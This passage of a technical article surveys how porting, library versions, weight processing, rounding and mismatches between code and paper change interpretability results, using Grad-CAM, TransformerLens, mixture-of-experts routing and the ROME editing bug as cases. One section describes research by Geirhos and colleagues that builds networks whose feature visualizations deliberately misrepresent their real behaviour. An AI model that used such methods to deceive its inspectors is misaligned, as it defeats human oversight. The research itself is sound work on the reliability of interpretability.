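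Functions with matching argument names may also compute different results. The deep-learning framework PaddlePaddle has a *local_response_norm* function with the same arguments and defaults as PyTorch's, but its documented formula does not divide α by n. Either the two functions differ or the documentation does not match the code. Running PaddlePaddle's function on the five-channel example would show which, because it would return either 26.1 or 59.5.

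### Grad-CAM on five machines

Attribution maps don't require the long optimization, so they should be easier to reproduce on fixed weights. Grad-CAM, a common method for image networks, weights each channel of a late layer by how strongly that channel raises the score of a chosen class. It then sums the weighted activations at each position and displays the result as a heat map over the image.

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, tested Grad-CAM on five hardware setups, two with graphics processors and three with ordinary processors. They first used two pretrained TensorFlow networks, Inception V3 and Xception. For each network, the classifications and heat maps were the same on all five setups, but the underlying numbers differed slightly. For a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten, Inception V3 gave "cocker spaniel" a probability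 of 0.567626 on one machine and 0.567619 on another.

The choice of network affected the pictures far more than the choice of machine. For the same photograph, Inception V3's explanation of "toy poodle" highlighted an empty area near the paws, and its explanation of "Persian cat" highlighted the paws again. Xception's explanations consistently highlighted the animals' heads. Because the two networks have different architectures, this contrast is not evidence about the attribution software.

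Leventi-Peetz and Östreich then trained two small networks to distinguish cats from dogs, fixing every seed they could. Training the simpler network twice on the same machine gave identical weights and heat maps. Training it on different machines gave completely different weights, although accuracy was similar (84.9% and 83.6%). One version correctly classified a photograph of a chow as a dog with 88% confidence, and the other classified it as a cat with 76% confidence. Their heat maps also differed, but the maps were for opposite answers, so the difference is only weak evidence about the stability of Grad-CAM itself.

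The second network, a small version of Xception, trained reproducibly only on CPUs. Making it reproducible on a GPU required replacing one type of layer and removing the skip connections, which left a network with "little in common" with the original.

The result for pretrained networks is reassuring about hardware, but the study compared only a handful of photographs, and only by eye. It also used only TensorFlow, so it did not test a port. A port of Grad-CAM should give the same map if it uses the same weights, layer and class score, and if its hidden activations and gradients match the original's.

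### Why matching pictures are weak evidence

A ported network's feature visualizations can look like the originals even if the two networks behave differently on ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose visualizations were unrelated to their normal behavior.

Their first method uses a "fooling circuit". Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D a unit that responds to donuts. The researchers trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for natural images and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. In simplified form, the circuit then computes

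B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is a large constant, say 1,000. For a natural image with D = 1 and F = 8, B is 0 and C is 8, so A is 8, just like the feather unit. During feature visualization E is 0, which forces C to 0 and makes A equal to D, so the optimization draws a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit across the last layer of Inception-V1 so that each class showed another class's picture. They could also make units show the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the circuit's classifier, E, sometimes made mistakes.

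A second method needs no classifier, because feature visualizations usually drive units to much higher activations than natural images do. The researchers modified ResNet-50, another image classifier, by adding units that stay inactive at the levels natural images produce and dominate at higher levels. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly identical, and the model's accuracy did not change.

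An accidental porting error is unlikely to resemble either construction, and the researchers consider deliberate deception of this kind rarely plausible. Their test of an unmodified Inception-V1 is more relevant. For each class, they compared the activations caused by its feature visualization with those caused by natural images of the class, layer by layer. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was typical for two natural images of the same class and 0 for images of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A port could therefore reproduce the picture for "cat" while mishandling activations that matter mainly for natural images of cats.

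Feature visualizations also need caution because each one only approximates the input at which a unit's activation is highest, and we can infer little about a function's other values from where it peaks. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, x and x²⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but when x is 0.9, x²⁰ is about 0.12. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, even knowing the exact minimum and maximum doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

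Pictures can still help check a port. Scrambled channels or the wrong weights would usually change them visibly, so a good match makes these errors less likely. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since a different number of steps or a missing transformation could also have caused it.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other evidence, such as natural images that activate the unit. They add that even this combination can fail, citing 2024 work by Nanfack and colleagues in which the natural examples could also be manipulated. A parity test, which compares the original and ported models on the same ordinary photographs, is a more direct way to check a port. It should also compare gradients, because feature visualization and Grad-CAM depend on them.

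## How can reimplementing a language model change what its internals show?

Researchers usually examine a language model through a library that loads published weights and exposes the model's activations. Some libraries reimplement the model in their own code, and some also alter its weights while loading them. Either step can change the internal values that a finding about an attention head or an SAE feature depends on, without changing the model's predictions.

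### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

Most open language models run in transformers, Hugging Face's library of PyTorch implementations. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, such code makes weights fairly easy to extract but activations much harder. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens to make activations easier to extract. Its original design, HookedTransformer, is a single transformer program with a hook at every notable activation. To support a new model, the developers convert its weights and reproduce its computations inside this program. An analysis written for GPT-2 can then run on Llama, Meta's family of open models, with the same hook names.

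A library that reimplements language models needs its own code for every architecture. In the migration guide for TransformerLens, the developers describe any divergence from the Hugging Face version as "a latent source of bugs". Several releases have corrected such divergences. The notes for version 2.2.0, reprinted in Safety's *Transformer-lens*, announce that the release "greatly improves model accuracy across the board", where accuracy means agreement with the original implementation. They list changes that make the code for GPT-2 match Hugging Face's exactly. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists more accuracy improvements in versions 2.9 and 2.10, and a fix in 2.15.1 to the way Llama encodes token positions. Neither set of notes gives the size of the errors, so it is unclear whether any published finding depended on them. Because the code changed between releases, a description of an experiment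 on GPT-2 in TransformerLens is incomplete without the version number.

NNsight, by contrast, wraps every module of an existing PyTorch model and exposes its inputs, outputs and gradients, so a researcher's edits run between the model's own steps (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). In one of the paper's examples, a few lines of code set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, while the rest of the computation is Hugging Face's code. The model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

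A wrapper avoids the errors a rewrite can introduce but keeps the original library's inconsistencies. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out that GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.model.layers`. Any change Hugging Face makes to its code also carries over directly to the experiment.

TransformerLens has since moved to wrapping too. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face implementation and uses a small adapter for each architecture to give the hooks uniform names. Larson reports that it supports 48 architectures, while version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. HookedTransformer still works in the 3.x releases, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

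Wrappers can also contain errors, because they sometimes recompute a step to expose its intermediate values. The commit history in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* records one case. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its attention vectors, and a setting specifies which coordinates form a pair. For one type of attention, TransformerBridge read this setting but never applied it. The attention component, tested on its own, differed from the original by up to about 0.005.

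### How weight processing works

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each attention layer and each MLP layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

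Most models normalize the vector before each layer reads it. In GPT-2, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Let x be the vector after the division, g the scales and c the offsets. If the next layer has weights W and bias b, it computes

W(g ∗ x + c) + b = (W diag(g))x + (Wc + b),

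where g ∗ x multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, and diag(g) is a matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A library can therefore replace W with W diag(g) and b with Wc + b, and drop g and c. This is called folding.

For example, let W = (1, 1), b = 0, g = (2, 1), c = (0, 3) and x = (1, −1). The original calculation gives g ∗ x + c = (2, 2), and the layer returns 4. After folding, the weights are (2, 1) and the bias is 3, so the layer still returns 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. The folded weights are easier to interpret because they show that the layer is twice as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, while the original weights suggest equal sensitivity.

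Next, the library can centre the writing weights, which means adjusting the matrices that write to the residual stream so that their outputs have a mean of zero. This has no effect on later layers or the logits, because layer normalization subtracts the mean of the residual vector anyway. For example, a residual vector of (4, 2, 0) becomes (2, 0, −2). Its length falls from 4.5 to 2.8, but layer normalization gives the same result for both vectors.

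This doesn't work for RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that Llama and many other recent models use. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it turns (4, 2, 0) into (1.55, 0.77, 0) and (2, 0, −2) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). For the same reason, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* includes an instruction to disable centring when folding RMSNorm.

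TransformerLens also folds value biases. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, with weights that add up to 1. The value bias adds the same constant to every value, so the average includes that constant whatever the head attends to. The library moves it from the individual heads into a single bias for the whole layer.

Finally, the library centres the unembedding by subtracting the average logit from every logit. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of (3, 1, 2), the average is 2 and the new logits are (1, −1, 0). Softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 in both cases, because subtracting 2 from every logit divides every exponential by the same number. The difference between the first two logits is still 2.

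### The same predictions with different attributions

Although the predictions stay the same, centring the unembedding can reverse a conclusion about which component produced them. Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the amounts that individual components contributed to it. Suppose that a head contributes (2, 2, 2) to the three logits and an MLP layer contributes (1, −1, 0):

| | Head | MLP layer | Total |
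|---|---|---|---|
| First token's logit, original | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| First token's logit, centred | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First logit minus second, original | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First logit minus second, centred | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The head appears to be the main reason for the first token's score in the original coordinates, but its contribution is zero after centring. The centred description is more useful, because adding 2 to every logit doesn't change the prediction. A researcher who attributes the difference between two logits reaches the same conclusion with or without centring.

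The other steps affect different measurements. Centring the writing weights changes the length of residual vectors and the angles between them, so different features may activate when an SAE trained on the original residual stream is run on the centred one. Apart from rounding differences, none of these steps changes attention patterns, so a head identified as an induction head by its pattern keeps that label.

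Folding value biases can change the result of an ablation. Suppose a head's output in some direction is 6, of which 5 comes from the constant bias and 1 depends on the text. Setting the head's output to zero removes 6 before folding but only 1 after, because folding moves the constant into the layer's output bias. Two researchers with the same weights could therefore disagree about the head's importance. Replacing the output with its average avoids the problem, since the average includes the constant. Activation patching avoids it too, because the old and new activations contain the same constant.

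TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes folding layer normalization as "mathematically equivalent", but also warns: "Folding changes weights; logits will not match HF." Both statements can be true because folding alone leaves every logit unchanged only in exact arithmetic. In practice, the computer rounds the new weights and adds numbers in a different order, so the logits differ slightly.

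The larger mismatch comes from centring the unembedding, which the same command does by default. For example, centring changes logits of (3, 1, 2) to (1, −1, 0), which give the same probabilities. The function's documentation states that centring changes the logits but not the log probabilities. A parity test between a processed and an unprocessed model should therefore compare log probabilities, or subtract each model's average logit before comparing logits.

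### The new default in TransformerLens 3.0

HookedTransformer's standard loading function folded and centered the weights automatically. TransformerLens 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, made this processing optional, and TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. The migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behavior. According to the project's README, activations now match Hugging Face's rather than the old HookedTransformer's.

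If a researcher moves an old script to the new loader and changes nothing else, its attributions can change on identical weights. Some changes come from the choice of coordinates, as with the head that adds 2 to every logit, but others are errors. An old script may multiply each component's output by the unembedding matrix and rely on the loader to fold the final scales g into that matrix. With unfolded weights, the script leaves g out. If g = (2, 1), a component's normalized output is (1, −1), and the unembedding weights for the difference between two tokens are (1, 1), the correct contribution is 2 − 1 = 1, but the script returns 0. This error affects even attributions of logit differences, which centring does not change.

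Other tools need unfolded weights. The tuned lens, which reads a model's provisional predictions from its intermediate layers, applies the final normalization itself, so the Tuned Lens tutorial loads GPT-2 with folding switched off. No setting is right for every method, so a paper needs to report which one it used.

Users may not notice the change of loader, depending on whether the old hook names still work. The migration guide states that they do work on TransformerBridge. If so, an old script runs on unprocessed weights without an error. The page on compatibility mode states that the old names work only after the user switches the mode on. If so, the script stops with an error, which is safer. But the user could then fix the error with `no_processing=True`, which restores the old names and leaves the weights unprocessed.

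That option helps researchers find the cause of a changed result. If an old analysis gives one answer with full compatibility mode and another with `no_processing=True`, weight processing caused the difference. If both runs give the same answer but it differs from the old result, something else in the software caused the change. The researcher must reload the model for each run because the function overwrites the weights and cannot restore them.

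### A layer that returns something else

Wrappers can be affected by changes in Hugging Face's library that have nothing to do with interpretability. Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple (a list of items) whose first item was the activations. Dumas reports that since version 4.54 of transformers, they have returned the activations as a single array, and that this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". The release notes, reprinted in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list six breaking changes, but not this one.

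Dumas does not describe the bugs, but they could arise from the way Python indexes tuples and arrays. In older code, output[0] selects the first item of the tuple, which holds the activations for all the prompts in a batch. When the output is an array, output[0] selects the activations for the first prompt only. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to output[0] to steer the model's answers on eight prompts. Under the new version, the same code steers only the first prompt. If steering raises some score by 0.8 on each prompt, the measured average increase falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the researcher may conclude that the vector has little effect.

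With a single prompt, the same code works correctly in both versions, so a quick check could easily miss the bug. The change can affect any finding that reads or edits a layer's output, including activation patching and SAE features. It does not affect HookedTransformer, which uses its own code for layers. Dumas's library, nnterp, runs tests whenever it loads a model, and these detected the change on the first day.

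### The same hook name in a different place

A hook name can also refer to different quantities in different architectures. GPT-2 and Llama normalize the residual vector before a layer reads it. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. In compatibility mode, several TransformerLens hooks for a layer's input give the residual vector before normalization. For OLMo 2 and models like BERT, these hooks instead give the residual vector after attention, according to the documentation. A researcher who compares activations from the same hook in Llama and OLMo 2 could mistake this difference in where the hook reads for a difference in what the networks have learned.

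DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models fit the scheme even less well, because they store keys and values, two of the three vectors that attention uses, in a shared compressed form. But they are less likely to produce misleading results. TransformerLens does not provide the separate input hooks for these models, so code that tries to use one should fail visibly.

The position of the normalization also matters for attribution. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined how the components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write to a direction associated with refusing a request. The contributions of all the heads, MLP layers and token embeddings should have added up to the amount present in the residual stream, but their sum was 3.05 times that amount. The program's check accepted the result because it required only that the ratio be at least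 0.90.

The calculation had used the heads' raw outputs. In a Llama-style model, these go straight into the residual stream, but in OLMo 3 they pass through RMSNorm first. If y is the sum of the heads' outputs, the layer actually writes

(γ / rms(y)) ∗ y,

where γ holds the learned scales and rms(y) is the root mean square of y. Multiplying each head's output by γ / rms(y) gives its true contribution, and with this correction the ratio fell to 0.9999. A library cannot make the correction once and for all when it loads the weights, because rms(y) depends on the text.

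Each layer has its own γ and rms(y), so skipping them inflated the numbers unevenly and distorted comparisons between layers. In this study, the MLP layers' share of the writing rose from 0.23 to 0.384 after the correction. A ranking of the components that matter most for refusal could also change. Experiments that edit activations and run the real model avoid this error because they don't split the residual stream into contributions.

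### Padding and start tokens

To process several prompts together, software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens and applies a mask so that the model ignores them. The model still computes activations at the padding positions, which are meaningless and can change between software versions. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, a user ran DistilGPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, on four tokens of text preceded by eight padding tokens. The first number in the output for the first padding token was −0.312 under transformers 4.50.0 and −0.072 under 4.52.3. The printed outputs for the real tokens agreed to about four decimal places.

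The user had trained a classifier on the model's output, and its scores changed after the upgrade. The user didn't explain in the thread how the classifier combined the positions, but averaging over all of them would produce such a change. The user printed the output at six positions, three of them padding. The average of the first number at each position is −0.98 in the old version and −0.68 in the new one. Over the three real tokens alone, it is −1.32 in both. Findings based on the last real token should therefore still hold after the upgrade, but those based on averages or SAE training data that include padding may not.

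Padding may also explain reports that a prompt gives different results alone and in a batch. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen describes this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a transcoder in its first layer. A fix for left padding had solved a similar problem in TransformerLens but not this one, and the cause remains unknown.

Start tokens are a related problem. TransformerLens can place a special token at the beginning of each prompt, but it switched this off by default for Bloom models in version 2.9 and Qwen models in version 2.11. Without the extra token, every other token moves one position earlier, so a script that reads position 5 will read a different token after the update. Even if the researcher corrects the position, attention patterns can change because attention heads have one fewer token to attend to.

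### Rounding and the choice of expert

In the models described so far, a small rounding error usually produces a small change in the output, but in mixture-of-experts models it can produce a large one. Some layers in these models contain many separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router scores each expert for the current token. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the token.

If two experts are almost tied for the last place, rounding can determine which one the router selects. For example, in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighboring numbers just above 2 are about 0.016 apart. Scores of 2.000 and 2.004 both round to 2, so they become tied. Another program that rounds slightly differently when computing the scores may select the other expert, which may substantially change the layer's output.

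According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, this is why mixture-of-experts models show larger errors than usual in the library. When the developers ran Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, in half precision, the absolute error of its logits had a standard deviation of around 0.002. A logit error of that size changes the odds between two tokens by only 0.2%. But close final logits are weak evidence that the internals match, because a different expert may still have processed the token. The developers recommend higher precision and unprocessed weights, but their advice for direct logit attribution requires processed weights.

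Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the choice of expert differs between two programs using identical weights. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for running models, and then passed the same texts through Megatron, a program for training them. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

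They then forced Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had chosen. This reduced the gap between the two programs' predictions, measured by KL divergence, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they found for Qwen3-8B, a similar model without experts. This is good evidence that routing caused most of the extra disagreement. Interpretability studies could reduce such disagreement by recording the experts chosen in the original software and reusing them in a port.

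Even the order in which a program adds the experts' outputs can change the text a model generates. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which sends each token to six experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, giving 720 possible orders. Zhu stopped the model at one layer, kept the experts and their outputs fixed, and changed only the order of addition and the rounding. Under one rounding scheme, the 720 orders led to 10 different continuations of the prompt "why the sheep". Under another, swapping the first two outputs made no difference, which left 360 distinct orders. For a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend called yesterday", 202 of these led to a story about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring and 45 to something else.

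These results show possible effects of rounding but don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Under the scheme that matched the model's own software, changing the order did not change the experts chosen or the text in any of 192 test runs. Zhu also found that two runs can produce the same token while their stored attention states differ, and that this difference can change the text several tokens later. Matching text is therefore weak evidence that a port has reproduced the internal computation.

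The most vulnerable findings are those about individual tokens, such as a claim that a certain expert processed a certain word, or a circuit traced through that expert on a single prompt. An expert's average behavior over thousands of tokens should be more stable, because rounding mostly moves tokens between experts whose scores were nearly equal. Activation patching needs particular care because the patched run may send a token to a different expert. The measured effect then includes that switch, and a port that rounds differently may not reproduce the effect.

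## What happens when the code differs from the published method?

A parity test compares a port with the original code, so a faithful port passes even if the original code does not implement the published method. Several laboratories can then reproduce a finding that is about the code rather than the published method. This happened with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact stored in a language model.

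### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a claim about where GPT models store facts. Using a form of activation patching, they added noise to the subject of prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and restored one internal state at a time. In GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, MLP layers in the middle of the network were decisive at the last token of the subject. If those layers store the fact, rewriting one of them should be enough to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

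An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear rule, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues call the vector that enters W a key, which represents the subject, and the vector that leaves it a value, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. (These are not the keys and values used in attention.) ROME computes the subject's key k, searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, and adds to W the matrix

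Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The first factor is the difference between the desired value v and the current value Wk. The second determines which keys the change affects. C summarizes the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse limits interference with other facts. The denominator scales the change so that (W + Δ)k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

A subject's key depends on the text before it. Meng and colleagues therefore generated 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, placed each before the subject, and averaged the resulting keys. The published equation uses this average everywhere k appears.

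### Two keys in one equation

The released code uses the averaged key in only some of these places. In the other two, it uses k₀, the key from the bare prompt without a prefix:

Δ′ = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀).

The mismatch is easy to miss because the calculation is split between two files, each of which looks reasonable on its own. *compute u* averages the keys over the prefixes and multiplies the average by C⁻¹. *compute v* runs the model on the bare prompt and uses the result for both Wk₀ and the denominator. EasyEdit, a library that collects many editing methods, has copies of both files.

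The released formula still makes the layer return the right value for the bare prompt, since (W + Δ′)k₀ = v, but the change Δ′ can be dangerously large because the formula's denominator can be close to zero. With a single key, the denominator is a kind of squared length and is always positive, whereas with two keys it measures how far they point in the same direction.

For example, suppose that C is the identity matrix (so it has no effect), that W currently returns 0 for every key, and that v = 6. Let the averaged key be k = (2, 0) and the bare key k₀ = (0.02, 1), which is almost perpendicular to it:

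| Keys in the formula | Change to W | Output for k₀ | Output for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged key throughout (published) | (3, 0) | 0.06 | 6 |
| Both keys (released code) | (300, 0) | 6 | 600 |
| Bare key throughout | (0.12, 6.00) | 6 | 0.24 |

The released formula gives the right output for the bare prompt but 100 times the intended output for the averaged key. A change this large also affects many unrelated keys. The published formula avoids this excessive output, but for this subject it hardly changes the answer to the bare prompt. When the two keys are similar, as they are for most subjects, all three formulas give similar results.

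### What the usual tests missed

In early 2024, researchers found that a single ROME edit could break a model. After one such edit, the model answered a prompt about travelling to a bay with "Italy Italy Italy" and little else. Akshat Gupta and colleagues named these "disabling edits", and two other teams observed them independently. These matching results suggested that ROME could not edit certain facts without breaking the model.

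In the first version of *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) reported that they searched ROME's objective and code at length for the cause of the disabling edits, found nothing, and rewrote the program from the published equation "as a last resort". To their surprise, the disabling edits disappeared. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) identified the two keys as the cause only in the conference version. They gave the name r-ROME to the version that uses only the averaged key, and p-ROME to the version that uses only the bare key.

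They tested all three versions on 5,000 facts from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of false statements for a model to adopt. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages, so a single low one pulls it down sharply. Efficacy is how often the model prefers the new answer to the old one, generalization is the same for paraphrased prompts, and locality measures whether other facts stay intact.

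| Test | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, separate edits | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 edits in sequence | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |
| GPT2-XL, separate edits | 89.35 | 89.18 | 87.15 |

When the researchers test edits separately, they restore the original model before each one, so a ruined model affects only one result. Edits that ruin the model are rare. A later study worked with 77 of them for GPT2-XL, out of 21,919 facts in CounterFact. If that is nearly all of them, about 1 edit in 285 ruins the model, which is too few to change an average much. But a random sequence of 5,000 edits would contain about 18, and the first would ruin the model for every edit after it.

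A ruined model can still pass part of the test. According to Gupta and Anumanchipalli, the word it repeats is usually the new answer, so the test counts it as preferring that answer. Checking whether the model could still write ordinary text or do other tasks would have revealed the problem sooner.

After the 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the original code scored 62% for efficacy, 59% for generalization and 52% for locality. Choosing between the answers at random would score about 50% on each. The corrected code, r-ROME, scored 98% for efficacy and 96% for generalization, but only 60% for locality, which measures how well other facts are preserved. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that r-ROME still gradually damages the model at this scale.

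The improvement on separate edits to GPT-J is less certain. All seven of the conference paper's figures for the original code on GPT-J match a row that the first version of the paper labels GPT2-XL, so one of the labels must be wrong. If the conference paper's label is wrong, 89.32 and 92.22 are results for two different models. r-ROME brought no gain on separate edits to GPT2-XL in either version. This doubt does not affect the sequential results, which come from a different experiment.

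### Why only some facts caused a collapse

The mismatch affects every edit, so it doesn't explain why most edits are harmless. Yang, Sun and colleagues independently found the same two keys, then looked for what the harmful edits had in common (*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, 2024).

They first separated the numerator of the update from its denominator. For GPT2-XL, the average denominator was 0.04 in edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 in normal ones, while the numerator's average size differed only by a factor of about two. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. The unedited GPT2-XL had a perplexity of 69. The worst single edit with the original code raised it to 26,085, but with the averaged key used throughout, no edit raised it above 71. GPT-J and Llama2-7B showed the same pattern.

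In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token in these models can attend only to itself, and its activations are unlike those of later tokens. In the layer of GPT2-XL that ROME edits, the keys of different first tokens were an average distance of only 0.58 from their center, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. The bare key therefore carried little information about the particular subject. Adding a random prefix moved the subject out of first position and gave it a normal key, so the two keys in the formula no longer resembled each other.

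Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B normally add a start token to each prompt, so the subject never comes first. Edits that ruined the GPT models did not ruin these three until Yang and colleagues removed the start token. The loading setting for start tokens could therefore determine whether a fact seemed impossible to edit. Yang and colleagues could not explain why a few other edits, with subjects that end in a period, harmed Llama2-7B. They also do not know exactly why first tokens behave so differently. Giving the first token the position code of the second made the collapse less severe in GPT2-XL but did not prevent it in GPT-J.

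Using consistent keys stopped the collapse, but the problem facts were still hard to edit. With the averaged key throughout, efficacy on these facts was only 5% for GPT2-XL, 31% for GPT-J and 19% for Llama2-7B, although it usually exceeds 90% on other facts. Efficacy was low because, as in the example above, an update designed for the averaged key hardly affects a bare key that points in a different direction. When Yang and colleagues also put a random prefix before the test prompts, efficacy rose to 100%, 100% and 91%, but generalization remained between 17% and 33%, compared with 42% to 50% for other facts.

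### Which conclusions change

ROME appeared unable to edit certain facts without destroying the model, mostly because of how the released code implemented it. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the corrected method can edit these facts safely but the edit often has no effect when the prompt begins with the subject. This limitation comes from how the model represents first tokens, not from the content of the fact.

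Yang and colleagues' diagnosis also offers a simpler explanation for an apparent difference between datasets. In their first version, Gupta and Anumanchipalli found disabling edits in CounterFact but not in zsRE, another set of facts. They suggested several reasons, including that CounterFact's statements are false and that zsRE's prompts are questions. The second reason fits that diagnosis, because questions such as "Who is the president of USA?" rarely begin with their subject.

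The mismatch affects Meng and colleagues' main result less. The corrected code also inserts most facts by changing one middle layer, so the claim that such a change is sufficient does not depend on the mismatch. But Gupta and colleagues note that ROME has been widely used in interpretability research and in work on removing information from models, and the effect on those studies is unknown. The first to recheck would be those that edited a model many times or used prompts that begin with the subject.

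### How the correction spread

A correction to the original repository doesn't automatically reach its copies. In the GitHub thread *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Gupta asked EasyEdit's maintainers to adopt r-ROME. The maintainers agreed, and Gupta submitted the code, but they postponed the work because of a conference deadline. Anyone who used EasyEdit's ROME in the meantime could have run the old formula, even if they had read about the error.

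The README of the corrected repository, reprinted in Ecosyste.ms' *Rebuilding ROME*, contains a mistake in its explanation of the error. It gives the old denominator with the bare key in both positions. In both the conference paper and the code, the denominator mixes the two keys. The README's version would not shrink when the two keys diverged, so it could not account for the collapse.

EasyEdit has had other errors that affected results. According to its change log, reprinted by Ecosyste.ms, its developers fixed "computational bugs" related to ROME and MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once, in November 2024 and updated a results table in their own survey. It is unclear from the log whether the mixed keys were among these bugs. In January 2024, the developers had reported that bugs in the evaluation of MEND, another editing method, slightly influenced its results. *CounterMoral*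 (2026), a study of editing moral judgments in language models, left out MEND after it performed unexpectedly badly. The researchers thought the cause was probably an implementation error in their editing library, but they did not demonstrate one.

### How common are such mismatches?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often code differs from the published method, because most mismatches come to light only when someone compares the two. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real cases from 72 papers, mostly in AI. It counted only meaningful conflicts with the published method, and excluded ordinary bugs and settings that a user can change. In 55% of the cases, the code did something different from what the paper described, as with ROME. In the rest, either the paper left out an important step that the code performs, or the code left out a step that the paper describes.

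The number of mismatches found between papers and their code depends heavily on how closely people look. Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched 10,636 user reports from 1,890 code repositories and confirmed 42 mismatches, so at most 2% of the repositories had one that a user had reported and the researchers could verify. They also found 50 mismatches in 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper, so up to 29% of those reports contained one. Neither figure is an estimate for papers in general, because users and reproducers miss some mismatches.

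The researchers inspected 20 papers more closely, using three language models to find candidate mismatches and checking them by hand. This brought the total for those papers to 129 mismatches, or more than six per paper. But they had chosen papers with at least one known mismatch, so a typical paper may have fewer. They also tested how well 22 models, the newest from February 2026, could detect mismatches automatically. The best model found 46.7% of the 92 real mismatches. The models had the most difficulty with steps that appeared in the code but not in the paper.

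One such case is a method for explaining graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. The paper describes training a three-layer network and then explaining its predictions. By default, the code also adds batch normalization after the first two layers, but the paper doesn't mention this. Someone who rebuilt the network from the paper would therefore be explaining a different architecture, and could mistake the effect of the missing batch normalization for an effect of retraining.

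## Do attribution maps stay the same when the network is retrained?

An attribution map describes only one trained network, even when the code is correct and unchanged. If a second network, trained in the same way and just as accurate, highlights a different area of the same X-ray, the first map may reveal more about the first network than about the disease. A doctor who takes the map to show where the disease is could then be misled.

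### The methods and the similarity score

The simplest attribution map is a gradient map, which measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps look noisy, so *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. It then multiplies that average by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which is often a black image. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image. Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late layer, so its maps consist of a few smooth patches.

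Researchers often compare two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines brightness, contrast and pattern. *On Vision Transformer Explainability for Personal Protective Equipment Detection* gives the formula for heat maps x and y as

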